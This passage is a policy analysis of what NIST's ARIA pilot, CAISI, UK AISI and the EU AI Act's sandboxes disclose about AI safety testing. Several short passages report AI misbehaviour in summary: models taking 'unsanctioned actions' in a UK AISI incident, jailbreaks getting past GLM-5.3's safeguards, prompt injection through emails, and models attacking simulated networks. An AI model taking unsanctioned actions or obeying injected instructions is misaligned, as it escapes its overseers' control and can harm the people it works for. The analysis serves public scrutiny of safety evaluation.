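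| The chatbot's replies | Publish them, anonymised | Publish them once the project ends |
| Testers' prompts | Publish them, anonymised | Keep its own recording, but not release it |
| Assessors' judgements, questionnaires and scores | Publish them, anonymised | Nothing, unless NIST shares them |
| Description of how the system works | Not covered | Not covered |

Suppose a tester mentions a nut allergy and the chatbot suggests a walnut salad. Only NIST can publish the prompt and the recipe together. The developer could release only the recipe, which looks harmless without the prompt.

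NIST has no duty to publish the data. Under the agreement, it intends to make the data public "at NIST's discretion", and nobody else can require it to. NIST may also share the data with other developers in the programme, so a rival could see a chatbot's failures before the public does. It may remove replies that people could consider offensive or inappropriate, which is understandable for a government website, but those replies are often the ones worth studying in a safety test.

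The lack of a clear rule in the last row of the table looks like an oversight. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) asked each team for a complete description of its base model, safeguards, data and earlier testing. A researcher would need this description to work out why one chatbot's guardrail worked and another's failed. But it isn't clear whether NIST must delete the description, may publish it, or must do something else with it, because it is neither a credential nor a chatbot's reply.

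Deleting the credentials protects the developer but prevents NIST from rerunning a test. The developer must keep its chatbot's starting state unchanged during the project, but can alter the chatbot or switch it off afterwards. The logs may then be the only record of how the tested version behaved, which makes them more important than logs from a product that anyone could test again.

The agreement lets NIST keep using the replies after a developer withdraws, but it has no such provision for after the agreement expires on 1 February 2027. A developer would have little reason to object to continued use, though, because it has already agreed that the replies are not proprietary.

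In return, developers get an impartial test and a commitment from NIST that the test will not be used for oversight, reporting or certification. Nothing in the agreement stops a regulator from reading the results once they are public, but developers know that taking the test is not an application for approval.

### What came out of the pilot

Amironesei and colleagues count five organisations and seven applications, which went through testing in September and October 2024. The report came out in November 2025. It includes the scripted prompts, the instructions to testers, totals for the assessors' judgements, and scores for three example systems labelled A, B and C.

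Guardrail violations fell from 29% to 18% of definite answers after calibration, but the drop is hard to interpret without the dialogues. Four assessors gave 964 answers about 508 dialogues. The totals count answers, so a dialogue that two assessors judged to be a violation appears twice. NIST (2025) splits the undetermined answers into 111 where the assessor could not decide and 223 where the assessor's response to an earlier question ruled out an answer to this one.

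In annotation work, calibration usually means getting assessors to interpret the rules the same way. But the calibrated set is also much smaller, at 267 answers, and contains no undetermined ones. Before calibration, only 185 of all 964 answers (19%) were "yes". Perhaps the assessors were too harsh at first, or perhaps calibration mainly turned unclear cases into clear passes. The smaller set may also have contained easier dialogues. Item-level results would show which explanation is right. They would also show the share of dialogues in which a chatbot broke a guardrail, which is probably the figure most readers want.

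Assessors gave only 62 answers about how conversations developed and 65 about the quality of the content, so most of the 508 dialogues had no assessment of either. Outside researchers could assess the rest if they had the transcripts.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) identifies application A as a travel planner built on a proprietary model, B as a TV chatbot built on an open-source model, and C as a meal planner built on a fine-tuned open-source model. It reports expert judgements on 196 sessions, presumably because these three applications account for only that many of the 508. If so, more than 300 assessed dialogues belong to applications whose scores the public hasn't seen. Before the pilot, NIST (2024) had said that the public would have access to the specific results of every technology it evaluated.

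Some of the published scores are also suspiciously similar. For superfluous information in sessions with ordinary users, the three systems scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 out of 10. In sessions with people trying to break the guardrails, all three scored 4.69. Three models doing different tasks would rarely match so closely, so these scores may reflect the method more than the chatbots. Someone with the underlying answers could probably check this quickly.

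The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from scripted testing, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the samples for this testing were small. NIST's script for the meal planner had eight prompts. They suggest several possible reasons why the chatbot did better with ordinary users. The users may have missed problems that the assessors caught, the model may perform poorly on automated single prompts, or the script may not resemble real use. Each problem would need a different fix. A developer can read its own chatbot's replies to work out which explanation is right, but an outside reader has only the scores.

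### Did NIST release the dialogues?

NIST expanded its plans for sharing the data as the pilot went on. In May 2024, it intended to offer selected output as a research collection. In its August plan, it promised participants all the evaluation data. In the programme's December design document, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that NIST planned to release the anonymised dialogues publicly after each evaluation series.

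NIST does not seem to have released the pilot's dialogues. It said it would post the pilot's documents, software and reports on its *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page, which listed no dialogues in June 2026. This is weak evidence, because the page also omitted the November 2025 report and may be out of date. NIST could have released the dialogues elsewhere, but the report's appendices give totals and scores, and the ARIA document it published in September 2026 is a manual for planning similar evaluations. It is also unclear whether the five participants ever received the full data.

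Privacy could explain some of the delay. The ordinary users began each task with a conversation on a topic of their choice, which may have revealed a good deal about them. The published scores use the opinions of only 19 such users, and the August plan called for federal government volunteers, so a colleague might recognise one from details such as a hobby and a home town.

NIST could release the scripted dialogues without any obvious legal difficulty. They raise no privacy concern because no human tester took part, NIST has already printed the prompts, and the developers agreed that the replies were non-proprietary. Releasing the dialogues would let outsiders check the test on which the meal planner scored worst.

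A participant might at least get to see the data, and NIST's evaluations are open to anyone who can submit a suitable system and follow the rules. A university group could in principle have joined the pilot by building a simple chatbot. It would have had to register within a period of only about two weeks and be ready to answer up to 2,000 prompts per task.

### What anonymity costs and what it buys

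The June 2024 *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) stated that the pilot report would identify every participant by name. The August version dropped this sentence. Under NIST's earlier FAQ, participants could anonymise their submissions. That was compatible with naming participants, since NIST could have listed the five organisations without revealing which chatbot each had submitted.

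The main problem for researchers is that the chatbots are not linked to their makers. Without that link, nobody outside can compare ARIA's findings with the developer's own safety claims or with results for the same model elsewhere, or check whether a later version fixed the fault. The descriptions of A, B and C help a little because they separate proprietary from open-source models, but three systems on three tasks are too few to compare those types. NIST also warns against comparing the scores. A housing office choosing a chatbot would learn nothing from the scores about any product it could buy.

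The agreement also lets a developer give up its anonymity by publicly identifying its application as the source of replies in a NIST publication, so long as it doesn't imply government endorsement. Developers have more reason to do this when their chatbots did well, so if developers used this right, the named results would look better than the full set.

However, NIST tests only what owners submit, so it needs volunteers, and anonymity presumably makes volunteering easier for a company worried about bad publicity. The pilot offers little evidence of how much easier. It attracted five organisations, but it combined anonymity with harmless subject matter and no regulatory consequences, so it doesn't show how many would have taken part under their own names. Anonymity is not always necessary, since NIST's face recognition tests name developers and still attract them.

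Even less is public about another exercise from the same autumn. The non-profit Humane Intelligence had worked with NIST on ARIA's public red-teaming, for which 457 volunteers signed up to try to make the chatbots misbehave. It then took some of the 30 highest scorers to a cybersecurity conference in October 2024 to attack AI office software from four model owners. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the event's partner only as an undisclosed part of the US government. A researcher who doesn't know which agency took part can't ask it for the logs or find out which agreement governs them.

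### The AI consortium's agreement

NIST uses a different contract, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), for its AI consortium, in which companies, universities and non-profits work with it on ways to measure AI. The statute governing CRADAs bars NIST from disclosing a member's trade secrets and lets it keep joint results confidential for up to five years. ARIA's agreement instead cites NIST's general research powers and its specific authority to work on AI. NIST could therefore treat test output as public by default in that agreement.

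Whether NIST can publish a safety failure can depend on which agreement covers the test. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous advice about handling a toxin, and takes its test records to the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security, which NIST is restarting. NIST cannot publish those records if they qualify as confidential business information. But if an ARIA tester had gotten the same advice from the model, the reply would be non-proprietary and NIST could publish it. NIST would no doubt withhold the dangerous details, but it could still tell the public that the failure happened and how often.

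The CRADA statute covers inventions in much more detail than test results, so the parties have to settle several points that matter for safety data in the contract. One is who may use and release the results, but the method of marking confidential information is probably more important in practice. If a member can mark a whole file as confidential without giving reasons, NIST has to dispute the marking before it can safely publish anything in the file. The parties also have to agree on how members review publications. A member whose model did badly could use a review period to correct a real mistake, or to delay the paper until the model is out of date.

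The template that NIST issued for the original AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 is no longer a reliable guide to these terms. NIST reopened the group to new members in May 2026 as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and has sent draft amendments to all original members with active CRADAs. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA may be able to join under a separate agreement. Members could therefore hold different rights in the consortium's data, at least until the original members have signed their amendments. A researcher who joins to get access to test results would need to know which version the owner of those results has signed.

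### Testbeds outside the United States

The European Union's testing and experimentation facilities leave more to private contracts. Since 2023 the EU and its member states have co-funded four networks of these facilities, covering health, farming, manufacturing, and cities and communities. Companies use them to try AI products in realistic conditions before launch. A firm that tests a driverless shuttle at a city site is a customer buying a service, even if public money has lowered the price.

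The EU's standard grant agreement does not give the European Commission ownership of a project's results, but the Commission may use the non-sensitive material it receives, for purposes such as policy and publicity. The agreement binds the organisations running the facility but not the shuttle firm, so rights in the shuttle's test logs would depend mainly on the firm's contract with the facility. A firm testing an unfinished product has reason to ask for confidentiality, and a facility that wants customers has little reason to refuse. If the facility never sent the logs to the Commission, the Commission's right to use what it receives would not cover them. American agencies have the same problem with data that is never delivered to them.

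Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took a more active part in its own test, working with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 on a red-teaming exercise about bias that covered nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues, who include a member of the authority's staff, report that the exercise provided data for building new tools such as test benchmarks. They do not say who else may use the transcripts. An agency that reuses transcripts in this way has a legitimate reason to withhold any that become part of a held-out test.

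## How much of governments' testing of frontier models is published?

NIST's agreements for testing frontier models (the most capable systems from the leading laboratories) do not appear to be public, unlike the ARIA agreement. The small NIST unit that runs the tests was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published evaluations carry the name CAISI. By May 2026 the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, and reports on two of them had probably been published.

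### Two reports from more than 40 evaluations

The institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it published two reports with UK AISI, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1.

On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST has listed only a small number of reports on particular models since 2024.

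| Published | Model | Developer | Joint with UK AISI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic (US) | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI (US) | Yes |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek (China) | No |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | No |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | No |
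| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Yes |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | No |

NIST gave its total while describing what its agreements with developers make possible, and it has announced no such agreement with a Chinese company. The total may therefore exclude Chinese models, in which case the public has seen fewer than 5% of the evaluations. If the total includes them, the five reports the centre had published by the spring amount to about one for every eight evaluations. That share could be a little higher, because the 2025 DeepSeek report covered several models.

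Some of the unpublished tests were of models that the government then restricted. In 2026 the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, and judges that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. Outsiders cannot check that judgement because the results are not public.

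### What the agreements are known to say

Participation is voluntary. NIST says the government may test models before and after release, and that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Officials from other agencies can take part, and testing can happen in classified settings. NIST says the purpose is to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear view of what AI can do. Its announcement does not mention publishing results.

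NIST has not disclosed who keeps the evaluation logs or for how long. It also has not said whether it may publish a finding without the developer's permission, whether the developer can review or veto a report, or whether anyone may train models on the transcripts. Most of what a safety researcher would want to know about access to the data depends on these terms.

Even the legal form of the agreements is uncertain. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) comes with no standard rules on data, so the data terms depend on its wording. A CRADA would at least bring the statute's rules on confidentiality. The centre has signed a CRADA with the non-profit OpenMined, but NIST has not said whether the agreements with Google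 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are CRADAs. Later in May the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, removed a section of its website describing those three agreements, and Transformer reports that it gave no explanation.

### The order, the halt and the framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme under which developers share new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners.

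The NSA decides which systems count as a "covered frontier model" (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Its director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A university group that wanted a result would therefore have to persuade the head of an intelligence agency, whereas before it could have asked a civilian laboratory.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources named Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the instruction, and expected CAISI to keep testing models internally. The White House gave the Journal only a general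 statement about the president's AI agenda.

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In the letter, in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help later researchers and the companies that build tests. He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI.

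The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and briefed companies on it at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the document. What outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings, who told the news site Axios that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the government would hold the submitted models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who had access to them. These would be access logs rather than evaluation logs. As reported, the briefings did not cover who would hold the test results.

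The framework also provides early access for "trusted partners", and it is unclear whether a foreign government could be one. That matters to UK AISI, which depends on developers to let it test models before release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours stronger federal rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Secrecy is harder to defend for a rulebook than for held-out test questions, because publishing a definition of "state-of-the-art" would not spoil any test.

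In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men, to whom Budd had written, to co-manage the centre.

By November the White House had asked staff at the US centre for AI safety to report informally to one of its offices, two former officials told the Associated Press. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the agency's story, reports that critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, though they pointed to no specific report that had been altered. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Cyber director Cairncross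 has since left the White House (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*), so it is unclear who now decides what the centre may publish.

### What came out after the halt

CAISI has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press also wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". It released a full report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported instruction, and two more evaluations followed. NIST has also published guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. In October, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark made in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

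The list includes no report about an American model, but the last such report came out in December 2024, before the June instruction, so an outsider can't easily tell what the instruction changed. It may have stopped reports that outsiders didn't know about. It may also have been short-lived or have exempted Chinese models.

The published evaluations are fairly detailed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long and gives scores, margins of error and software settings. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The report also gives scores for three American models: 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. CAISI ran this test on the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which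 ordinary customers cannot do. CAISI therefore published results that presumably depended on special access, but in a report about another company's model.

UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) six days later. The two institutes had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of 10 attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, it did not gain the ability to run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. This time the institutes did not name the American models.

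The two July reports also give different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2. The first gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and the second gives 24%. The institutes may have used different settings, or one may have allowed the model more computing power. The gap doesn't affect any conclusion about Kimi K3, which scored 32%, but readers can't explain it without item-level results, which neither institute published.

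Even without logs, such reports let readers check what a developer claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept secret. According to NIST, CAISI found a similar gap for DeepSeek V4, which looked competitive with American models in its developer's own report but did worse on some tests the developer had not featured. An agency choosing between American models would like the same check, but CAISI hasn't published one of an American developer's claims since 2024.

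### Consent, classification or policy?

The most innocent explanation for this pattern is that CAISI needs the developer's consent to test some models but not others. The Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and tested it on its own servers, so Z.ai had no chance to demand confidentiality. Anthropic was also free to test its rival's GLM-5.3 without permission. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. By contrast, CAISI can get an unreleased American model only if the developer hands it over, and the developer can ask for secrecy in return.

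However, CAISI could publish some results without consent. It used the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its safeguard tests in the GLM-5.2 report, and it could write a report about either model on the same basis. It also published the Kimi K3 results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so it evidently didn't need a model to be downloadable before reporting on it.

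American open-weight models are the most useful test. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss, in August 2025, and CAISI could download it as freely as it later downloaded GLM-5.2. CAISI tested gpt-oss as a point of comparison in its first DeepSeek report, but it has not published an evaluation with an American open-weight model as the main subject.

Classification explains at most part of why governments' test results go unpublished. The June order makes the government's assessment of cyber capabilities secret, yet CAISI published cyber scores for Mythos Preview the following month. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's official job as leading unclassified evaluations. Reports on American models had also stopped about 18 months before the order. Classification could still account for some unpublished tests, especially those since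 June or those done in classified settings, but outsiders cannot count them.

A deliberate policy fits the record best. The reports on American models ended with the Biden administration, and every later report has been about a Chinese model. Lutnick presented the first DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", in a statement NIST published with the results. Budd's letter singled out the reports on Chinese models for praise. The centre's written remit covers both American and "adversary" systems, so publishing reports on only one of these groups looks intentional.

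The selection of results for publication affects which developers face public scrutiny, and American developers face less of it from their own government. The selection doesn't make the individual reports unreliable. CAISI fixed its set of tests for DeepSeek V4 in advance, so that it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available attack of one kind, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take over an AI agent.

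That choice has a decent defence, because CAISI is small, American laboratories publish their own safety documents, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is out. Confidentiality clauses in the unpublished agreements might also prevent CAISI from publishing the results of its privileged tests. A CAISI report on an American open-weight model would weaken the policy explanation considerably, since CAISI would need no one's consent to produce it and the August framework excludes open models.

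### What UK AISI publishes

The British institute also relies on voluntary access, but it has published much more about American models. For example, its December 2026 report on Zero Energy, the simulated network that two OpenAI models broke into, names both models and gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost as $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute also disclosed reasons for caution: it had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. A government or hospital could use a report like this to decide how urgently to improve its defences.

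UK AISI's account of the July 2026 incident was more awkward for everyone involved, but the institute still named the models. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Within five months the institute was publishing results on newer OpenAI models, again with safeguards off. One case doesn't prove much, but the bad publicity did not end OpenAI's cooperation.

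The institute also publishes comparisons. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) describes the institute's first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattacks. The institute named GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that the gap had shrunk during 2026.

Developers also publish findings from government tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or the parties may have kept its findings private. The weakness of this route is that the developer can choose what to include.

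It is unclear how much say developers have over UK AISI's own reports. A company might only correct factual errors and flag dangerous details, or it might be able to delay or soften a report. It is also unclear what share of its tests the institute publishes, so its longer list of reports doesn't prove that it publishes a larger share than CAISI.

The comparison still makes it less likely that CAISI's silence is mainly due to companies withholding consent. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept public reports from a foreign government's institute on tests of their most capable models with safeguards off. They might have negotiated stricter terms with their own government, but there is no obvious reason they would need to.

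Funding may explain part of the difference. ABC News puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer reports a ratio of almost six to one, but it includes a further $5 million a year that CAISI receives from a loan, so the two figures roughly agree. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. A larger institute can write more reports, though CAISI had enough staff to write six about Chinese models.

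### Do published findings change what companies do?

Publication is worth less if developers ignore the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, released in November 2026, attempts to measure whether they do. Casper, Singh and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and independent testers published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings and classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

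Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. In 154 of those cases (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments did not respond much more often. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action for only one.

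These numbers are discouraging, but they measure whether companies publicly acknowledged the findings, which is a much stricter standard than whether they acted on them. If an institute reported that a chatbot will explain how to disable a hospital's alarms, and the developer added a filter the next week without announcing it, the study would count that as no response. A company's lawyers might well prefer an unannounced fix, since crediting the finding would amount to admitting the fault.

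The study also can't show whether publishing works better than telling the company in private, because it covers only published reports. NIST relies on private feedback for what it calls "driving voluntary product improvements". That could work well, because a developer may fix a fault faster if it isn't also handling the press, and may give testers better access next time. But the public has no list of what CAISI found in its 40-odd evaluations, so it can't count how many problems the developers fixed. CAISI could produce that count by rerunning its original tests on the versions that the companies eventually released.

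## What must regulatory sandboxes and public-service pilots disclose?

CAISI and UK AISI can test unreleased models only while developers choose to cooperate. A regulator that runs a sandbox has more leverage. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a firm try a product under supervision and may offer it free advice, protection from fines, or permission to do something the law would otherwise forbid. In exchange, the regulator could ask for safety data that it is allowed to publish. In practice, regulators collect a lot of information but keep most of it private.

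### The EU's exit report

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's main law on AI. Its Chapter VI requires every member state to have at least one sandbox where firms can develop and test AI systems before selling them.

Suppose a firm has written software that ranks applicants for social housing. The firm first agrees a sandbox plan with the national authority, covering the aims, methods, conditions and timetable. The authority then supervises the test, looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and can stop it if nothing else would deal with a serious risk. If the firm keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaching the Act, but the firm remains liable for any damage the software does to other people.

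When the firm leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the firm's activities there, the results and the lessons. The firm can use this report to help show that its product complies with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must take it "positively into account".

The authority may publish the exit report only if the firm explicitly agrees. Even the European Commission and the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives, need the firm's agreement to read it. If the software wrongly pushed 60 disabled applicants down the list, the firm could keep the report of that failure from the public and from both EU bodies. Firms will probably agree mainly when the results are good, just as ARIA developers will probably use their right to name their own chatbots mainly when the results are good.

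The firm has no such veto over the authority's annual report, which must cover incidents and lessons learnt. The authority must publish the report or an abstract of it online. But the Act doesn't require the authority to name products or count failures, and an abstract could leave out the incidents.

The European Commission's *Article 59* lets a sandbox project reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the project serves a substantial public interest. The authority must then publish a short summary of the project, its objectives and its expected results. Article 59 does not require publication of the actual results, which stay in the firm's technical documentation. While it is in the sandbox, the firm must keep its logs of how it processed the personal data, but it may not have to keep them afterwards.

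### Tests on real people

Firms can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. "High-risk" is the Act's category for AI used in sensitive areas, such as hiring, policing and access to public benefits, and in the safety components of some products. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* reproduces the conditions. A firm that wants to run a test must send a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. In many countries, testing can start if the authority hasn't replied within 30 days. Participants must normally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time and ask the firm to delete their personal data. A test can last up to six months and be extended once for up to six more.

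The firm must report any serious incident to the authority. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines: 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The firm must also tell the authority before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule is useful for safety research because it helps preserve evidence.

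But "serious incident" covers only death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Near misses don't count. If the housing software rejected an eligible applicant and a clerk corrected the mistake the same afternoon, the firm would probably have nothing to report.

Researchers may not even know that a test took place. Firms have to register most of these tests in an EU database, but under Article 71 only the authorities and the Commission can see an entry unless the firm agrees to make it public.

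In July 2026 the EU added another route for testing, Article 60a, which covers products such as vehicles and machinery. Countries can choose whether to allow these tests. If they do, firms must report serious incidents and final outcomes, but the Article 60 duty to register tests doesn't carry over. A city could therefore host a driverless shuttle test that doesn't appear even in the closed part of the database.

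| Record | Who receives it | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit report | The firm; the Commission and the AI Board if the firm agrees | If the firm and the authority both explicitly agree |
| Sandbox's annual report | The Commission and the AI Board | Every year, in full or as an abstract |
| Summary of a project that reuses personal data | Anyone | During the project, but with expected results only |
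| Registration of a real-world test | Authorities and the Commission | If the firm consents |
| Serious incident report | The national authority, which notifies the Commission | No duty to publish |
| Final outcomes of a real-world test | The national authority | No duty to publish |
| Evaluation logs | Whoever the test plan or contract names | No duty to publish |

Most public-service pilots fall outside the testing rules. Article 60 covers tests done before a product goes on the market, but an agency usually buys a chatbot that is already on sale. A chatbot that only answers tenants' questions probably isn't high-risk either, although software that decides who gets a home might be.

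### Confidentiality and deletion

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act must also protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and exercise their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose.

The deletion rule may harm research more than the secrecy does. A regulator that kept the logs from 50 sandbox projects could later let researchers look for failures common to those projects, but under Article 78 it would have to justify keeping them. It might argue that it still needs the logs for "evidence-based regulatory learning", which is one of the official aims of the sandboxes. The argument seems reasonable, but a cautious official under pressure from a firm's lawyers may prefer to delete the files.

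Margoni and King (2026) point out that the duty of confidentiality in Article 78 is subject to the lawful-disclosure and public-interest exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which can protect a whistleblower who exposes wrongdoing. These exceptions would help an employee who reveals a cover-up more than a university that wants 2,000 ordinary test results. Authorities can also still issue warnings.

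### A late start and an unfinished rulebook

Article 78's confidentiality duty has applied since August 2025 and most of the AI Act since August 2026, according to the timetable in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). But member states now have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year longer than the original Act allowed. A sandbox that opens on that date won't owe its first annual report until August 2028.

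Under the same timetable, the main rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk. Articles 60 and 73 already apply, but a firm could argue that they cover few, if any, systems until the definition takes effect.

The Commission must also set binding, detailed rules in an implementing act. The EU AI Act's *Article 58* requires these rules to cover exit reports and the terms for participants, and to make it easier for individual researchers, among others, to take part. The European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes* invited comments on a draft until 13 January 2026. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), commented on the draft on 6 March, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) found that the Commission had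 not adopted it by 1 April. The Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version since.

In a recital to the draft, the European Commission weighs the sharing of results against the confidentiality duty in Article 78. The final version cannot remove the firm's veto over the exit report, because the AI Act itself grants that veto. But the final version could require every exit report to include a short section suitable for publication, with the number of tests and the types of failure. A firm could refuse to release that section, but it could no longer argue that separating the safety findings from its trade secrets would be too much work.

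A country that required more openness from its sandboxes might lose firms to its neighbours. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warns that firms might deliberately choose less stringent sandboxes, and a firm with a weak product could easily consider a publication requirement stringent.

Member states have also agreed common principles for all sandboxes, not only those for AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported the agreement on 4 December. The agreed text suggests that countries set terms on intellectual property and confidential information, and it includes guidance on collecting and analysing results. But it is a recommendation, so it leaves the veto in place. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes the Commission's September proposal for it as looking like a modest, non-binding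 exercise.

Spain set up its sandbox before the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the sandbox led the national AI authority to publish compliance guidelines for the Act in December 2025. Such guidelines can help other firms comply, but they don't let a researcher check how any particular system failed.

### Schemes in Britain, Utah and Singapore

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox called AI Airlock for AI medical devices. Its pilot included four products and ended in spring 2025. One was a Philips tool that used a language model to summarise radiology reports, and another was an AutoMedica assistant that answered clinicians' questions using medical guidelines. The firms worked with the regulator and outside experts on what evidence would show the products were safe.

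The MHRA published reports that named the products and discussed problems such as invented answers and the difficulty of monitoring a device after sale. It does not appear to have released the underlying test outputs. A hospital could use the reports to decide what to ask a supplier, but not to check whether the Philips tool tended to leave out a particular kind of tumour.

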